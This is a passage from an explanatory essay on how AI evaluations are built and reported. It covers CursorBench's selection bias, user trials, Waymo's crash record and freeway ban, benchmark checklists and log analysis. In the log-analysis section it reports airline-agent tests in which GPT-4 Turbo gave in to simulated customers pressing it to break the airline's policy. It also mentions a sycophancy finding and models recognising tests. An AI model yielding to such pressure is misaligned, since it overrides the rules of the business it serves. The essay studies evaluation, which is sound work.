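The ChatGPT replays can show whether a reply is acceptable, but not whether it solved the user's problem, because a conversation has no answer key. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, avoids this problem by tracing finished code back to the request that led to it. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the requests in its benchmark, CursorBench, come from its own engineers' daily work, and the descriptions are deliberately short and vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* gives two examples: an error trace followed by the word "fix", and a task in which the user blames the wrong part of the program and the model has to detect the mistake.

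This solves much of the wording problem but less of the selection problem. A request can enter the benchmark only if it led to code that an engineer kept, so failed sessions drop out, as unsolved bugs do from SWE-bench. Cursor's engineers also build developer tools, so their vague requests may be easier to interpret than a beginner's. The company still collects and cleans the tasks, but it refreshes them regularly, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*, which makes leaked answers less of a problem.

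The bigger drawback is that CursorBench is an internal test. Epoch AI describes a public leaderboard with each model's score, cost and number of steps, but outsiders have to trust Cursor's account of the tasks. That matters because Cursor also makes models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but moved ahead on CursorBench when all the models used default settings. Composer may be better at what people ask for in Cursor, or it may have learned the habits of the engineers who supplied the test. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without seeing the tasks.

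### Trials with users

In a trial with people, the evaluator randomly assigns them to use the system or to do the job as they usually would, then compares how well the job turns out. The trial captures what happens after the model answers. In the study by Bean and colleagues, only this test revealed how often patients ignored a correct suggestion. The trial measures the combined effect of the request, the conversation and the person's judgment, so it can't show by itself which of them went wrong.

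Trials need many participants to detect modest effects. If 50% succeed without the system and 55% with it, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials are also slow, and role-playing or short training can bias the result, as in the medical and laboratory trials.

A company with a live product can do this more cheaply by giving different users different models. Cursor says it combines online and offline evaluation to keep its view of model quality in line with what developers experience. Such a company could also test preparation directly by asking half its users to describe the correct behaviour in a sentence before the agent starts work. It could then compare how many bugs each group gets fixed to measure how much that sentence helps in real use. But companies tend to measure whatever they can record automatically, such as whether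 a developer kept the code, and developers sometimes keep bad code.

### Waymo's record after release

Measuring a system after release removes the need to imitate real use, but the result covers only the conditions the system has met and the outcomes somebody counts. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has some of the best data of this kind. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates human drivers would have had. To make the comparison fair, Waymo uses police records from the areas where it operates, adds an allowance for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

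Independent researchers also found a large benefit. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles versus 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the institute's results differ from Waymo's on where the cars do best. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's reductions as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes in those cities are 71%, 65% and 90%.

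The institute's crash rate for Waymo is nearly twice Waymo's own rate for injury crashes, so the institute probably counts more minor crashes. In Waymo's data, the cars' injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 across cities, while the estimated human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Much of the difference between cities in how Waymo compares with human drivers therefore comes from the human rate.

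On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier. Another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the regulator cited "recurring incursions" despite the company's corrective actions.

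The ban and the 82% are compatible because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Waymo's comparison also counts injuries, and the company says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so even a comparison that included freeways would not have recorded them. To judge this risk, a regulator would want to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. Without the number encountered, three cars in one closure would be weak evidence, but the problem returned after an attempted fix, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

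A long record also mixes old and new versions of a system. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the record by version would leave too little data for each. Even 271 million miles are too few to compare fatal crashes. Waymo also says it uses a separate process to decide whether new software is ready. Using a separate process seems right, since a record of past driving can't show that new software is safe.

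American companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to a federal regulator. AI developers would struggle to compile a comparable record for an assistant, because a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad. Developers therefore have to search their own conversation records for failures, using graders that also make mistakes.

### What checklists and logs reveal

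Readers of an evaluation usually can't repeat any of these measurements, so they depend on what the evaluator reports. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers tasks, grading and reporting. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven, and reporting shortcomings in all ten.

The items on tasks would expose several kinds of accidental preparation. Builders should keep the agent away from the answers, clear anything left over from earlier tasks, and specify the versions of the tools in the prompt. The last item could have prevented the mismatch that spoiled some runs on SWE-Bench Pro V2. But none of these items covers how the wording compares with what users write, or how many tasks the builders threw out. Some may encourage selection. For example, the checklist recommends an automatic solver to show that each task is set up correctly,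 and one is easiest to write for tasks with a single clear solution.

Logs give more detail about what happened during the test, including the instructions and material an agent received, every command and its result, and the final answer with its grade. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* presents a case study of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, had two other models judge from the logs whether the answers deserved to pass, and checked the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answers that were inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the agents' average chance of succeeding five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

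The researchers conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of what the agents could do. But part of the rise comes from their focus on tasks that almost every agent fails, since removing such tasks raises the average whatever the cause of the failures. They were right to remove the tasks with wrong answers, but removing the ones with unclear customers is more debatable if an airline wants to know how the agent would handle its actual callers.

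Their other finding, which required the logs, concerns 13 of the remaining tasks, in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would find a large difference between two agents that look equal on the leaderboard.

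Critics object that log analysis is expensive and relies on models that also make mistakes. The paper replies that a judge reads a log only a few times, whereas the agent processes its growing history at every step. It also argues that spotting a particular behaviour is easier than doing the task. These arguments are fairly convincing for evaluators who read their own logs. Publishing logs is harder, because they can leak test questions, trade secrets and personal data. The paper suggests redaction and restricted access for independent evaluators, which is probably the most outsiders could hope for with material like OpenAI's conversations.

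### What a report should state

Even complete logs omit tasks the evaluators never ran, wording they replaced before the test, and people who would have been present in real use. Some of these people are *missing opponents*, who would work against the system, such as the security team absent from Zero Energy. A report has to supply this information separately.

| Preparation | What complete logs show | What the report should add |
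|---|---|---|
| Tasks excluded | Nothing | How many tasks the evaluators considered, how many they dropped, and why |
| Changes to wording | The final wording | A sample of original requests, and who rewrote them |
| Material supplied | Everything the model received | Which of it a user would have had to find |
| Scaffold | Tools, instructions and each step | Limits on time and tokens, and whether the product uses the same scaffold |
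| Simulated parties | Every message | Which model played the part, its instructions, and any comparison with real people |
| Missing opponents | Nothing | Who would resist, attack or mislead the system in use |

Most of this can be reported briefly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a run of Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, in a few lines. The agents worked in a Linux container with a command line and Python. The researchers told the agents that they were solving security tasks, but not explicitly that this was an evaluation. That last detail is useful to readers who worry about models recognising tests.

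The number of excluded tasks is probably the most useful addition, because readers can't work it out from anything else. OpenAI's count of the tasks it removed from SWE-bench made it possible to estimate how GPT-4o did on them. A better report would also include a score on those tasks, with a warning about their faults.

### The case for tidy tests

Some evaluators may reasonably prefer to keep standard tests as they are. A fixed set of clear tasks is cheap, and anyone can run it again next year and get comparable results. When a model fails a clear task, its developer knows that it couldn't do the work, whereas a model that fails a vague task may have been capable but guessed wrongly what the user wanted. Public tests also protect buyers from companies that grade their own products. Composer ranks lower on other coding benchmarks than on CursorBench, and nobody could have noticed this if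 CursorBench were the only one.

These are good reasons to keep tidy tests, especially for tracking progress and finding out what a model can do. The argument that tidy tests are better for comparing models is weaker. It holds if preparation helps every model about equally, or if one model is so far ahead that unequal help can't change the order. But sparse requests reordered the middle of the ranking in *RealSWE*, and Gringras found that one scaffold erased nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Llama 4 on sycophancy. A buyer choosing between two models with similar scores can't assume the higher scorer will do better in use.

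Evaluators can publish the score on prepared inputs for comparison and also rerun a few hundred of the same tasks with requests worded as users would send them. By the earlier calculation, this would take 328 extra runs per model, which the benchmark's existing graders could mark.
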